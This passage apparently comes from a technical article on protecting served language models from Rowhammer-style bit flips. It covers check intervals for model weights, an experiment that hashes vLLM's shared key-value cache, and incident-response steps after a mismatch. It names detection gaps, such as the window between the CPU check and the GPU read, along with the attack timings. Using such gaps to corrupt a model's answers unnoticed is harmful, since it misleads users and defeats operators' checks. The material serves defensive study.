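The argument in *LM-Fix* would fail even if every attack took days, because the exposure window starts when the weight changes, however long the attacker spent preparing. With one check per day, an attacker who prepared for four days could still alter up to a day's answers. The operator should instead choose *T* based on how many altered answers they can tolerate. To keep that number below 1,000 on the busy server, *T* must be at most 1,000/11.4 − 8.75, or about 79 seconds.

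An attack's speed does matter if the attack needs many flips. If each of SilentStriker's 50 flips took one burst of 128 milliseconds and every burst succeeded, the attack would take 6.4 seconds. A rolling pass of 0.9 seconds would detect the early flips before the attacker had finished.

The shortest window is about 10 milliseconds, during which programs can still use corrupted data after ECC has detected an error it can't correct. A model serving a single user can produce one more token in that time. A software check can't usefully run that quickly, and ECC has already detected the error. The server only needs to hold each token slightly longer than 10 milliseconds and discard it if the GPU reports an error. This keeps corrupted tokens out of the answers, but it doesn't protect the machine. Lin and colleagues needed less than 1 millisecond of the window to gain root on a host with its IOMMU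 off.

### An experiment with the key-value cache

Yamamoto and Matsuura tested a check that runs immediately before use, but on cached data rather than weights. They worked with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. When many requests start with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, vLLM computes the keys and values for that text once and reuses them for all of those requests.

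They first used software to flip single bits in the shared blocks and measured the damage without a check. A flip changed 20% to 92% of the answers that used the block, depending on the bit's position. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, the altered answers nearly always remained fluent. In one such answer, a suggested label for an atom changed from "Helium" to "Oxygen". The effect didn't fade over the next 100 requests, so the number of altered answers grew steadily while the block stayed in the cache.

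Their SHA-256 check, which runs each time a new request reuses a block, detected all 120 flips in the test and raised no false alarms. After a mismatch, vLLM discards the block and recomputes it from the original text. This limits the damage to one batch of requests, however long the block would otherwise have stayed in the cache.

That one batch remains exposed because the CPU checks the block before the GPU reads it, and a flip between the two steps goes undetected until the block is next reused. A request can also use a new block before the software has computed the block's reference hash. Yamamoto and Matsuura suggest that hashing on the GPU would narrow both gaps.

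In the published test, the model produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference well within the noise. This tells an operator little about a busy server, because the test handled one request at a time on a DGX Spark, a small computer whose CPU and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, each 2.25-mebibyte block would have to cross the link to the CPU.

The check would be slow for long shared texts. A text of 10,000 tokens fills 625 blocks, or about 1.5 gigabytes. One CPU core running SHA-256 at 1 gigabyte per second would need 1.5 seconds to hash them. The server GPU from the earlier examples could recompute the whole cache for this 8-billion-parameter model in as little as 40 milliseconds, so the check would take far longer than the work the cache saves. Hashing on the GPU at 388 gigabytes per second would take about 4 milliseconds, which makes the check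 worthwhile.

Yamamoto and Matsuura offered their patch to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026, but the maintainers declined it because they did not consider the threat plausible in current deployments. Nobody has yet used Rowhammer to hit a chosen shared block, and nobody has publicly demonstrated Rowhammer flips on server GPUs, so their view is defensible for those GPUs. It is less convincing for workstation cards, especially since the results in *GPUThor*. The check was optional and took only about 100 lines of code, so including it would have imposed little on operators who didn't want it.

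### What to do after a mismatch

When a weight check fails, the operator should do the following:

1. Stop releasing answers, including finished ones that the server is still holding.
2. Hash the block again, in case the error was in the hashing or in a cache.
3. Save the altered block before overwriting it, along with the GPU's error log and a list of the programs that were running.
4. Reload the layer from a verified copy and check it in GPU memory.
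5. Discard the key-value cache and generate the withheld answers again.
6. Find the answers released since the last good check of that block, and repeat or withdraw the important ones.

The fifth step is easy to overlook. The cache may contain values that the model computed with the altered weights, and their hashes would still match.

Reloading a layer may fix it only temporarily if the new copy goes into the same weak memory cells. NVIDIA's cards can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one at the next reset, but only after ECC detects an error it can't correct. A failed hash doesn't trigger the replacement, so the operator has to move the layer to another part of memory or take the card out of service.

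After its automatic repair, *LM-Fix* reruns the request and alerts an administrator if the fault persists. This keeps the service running but gives an attacker more attempts. Stopping the GPU after every mismatch would instead let an attacker shut down the service by triggering mismatches. Lin and colleagues estimate that a GPU would be unavailable for 22.7% of the day if it had one uncorrectable ECC error per hour and the cloud machine took 0.3 hours to restore each time. A reasonable rule would be to reload once automatically, then move the model to another machine if a second mismatch follows within a day.

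*LM-Fix* deliberately treats attacks and accidental faults alike. This makes sense for the first few seconds, because the model's answers are equally unreliable in both cases. After that the difference matters, since reloading a layer fixes a random fault but doesn't remove an intruder.

The saved block is the best evidence, because comparing it with the correct copy shows which bits changed. A single flip in a low fraction bit is most likely an accident. A random flip in a 16-bit weight has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit, so three flips that all hit it would be a 1 in 4,096 coincidence. If a whole row of weights has changed to other plausible values, somebody has almost certainly written to memory.

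The error log can support either explanation. Lin and colleagues say that a sudden rise in replaced rows or corrected errors can reveal Rowhammer. But a log without such a rise doesn't rule out an attack, because an error that ECC misses doesn't cause a row replacement.

The operator can also test the card without any customers' programs on it. If errors continue, the card is probably faulty, because a few bad cards cause most accidental errors. If they stop, the operator should examine the programs that had been running. If the evidence points to someone with write access, the operator should assume that the host may be compromised too, as in *GPUBreach*, then reinstall it from a clean image and replace every key that was on it, including the one for the weight check.
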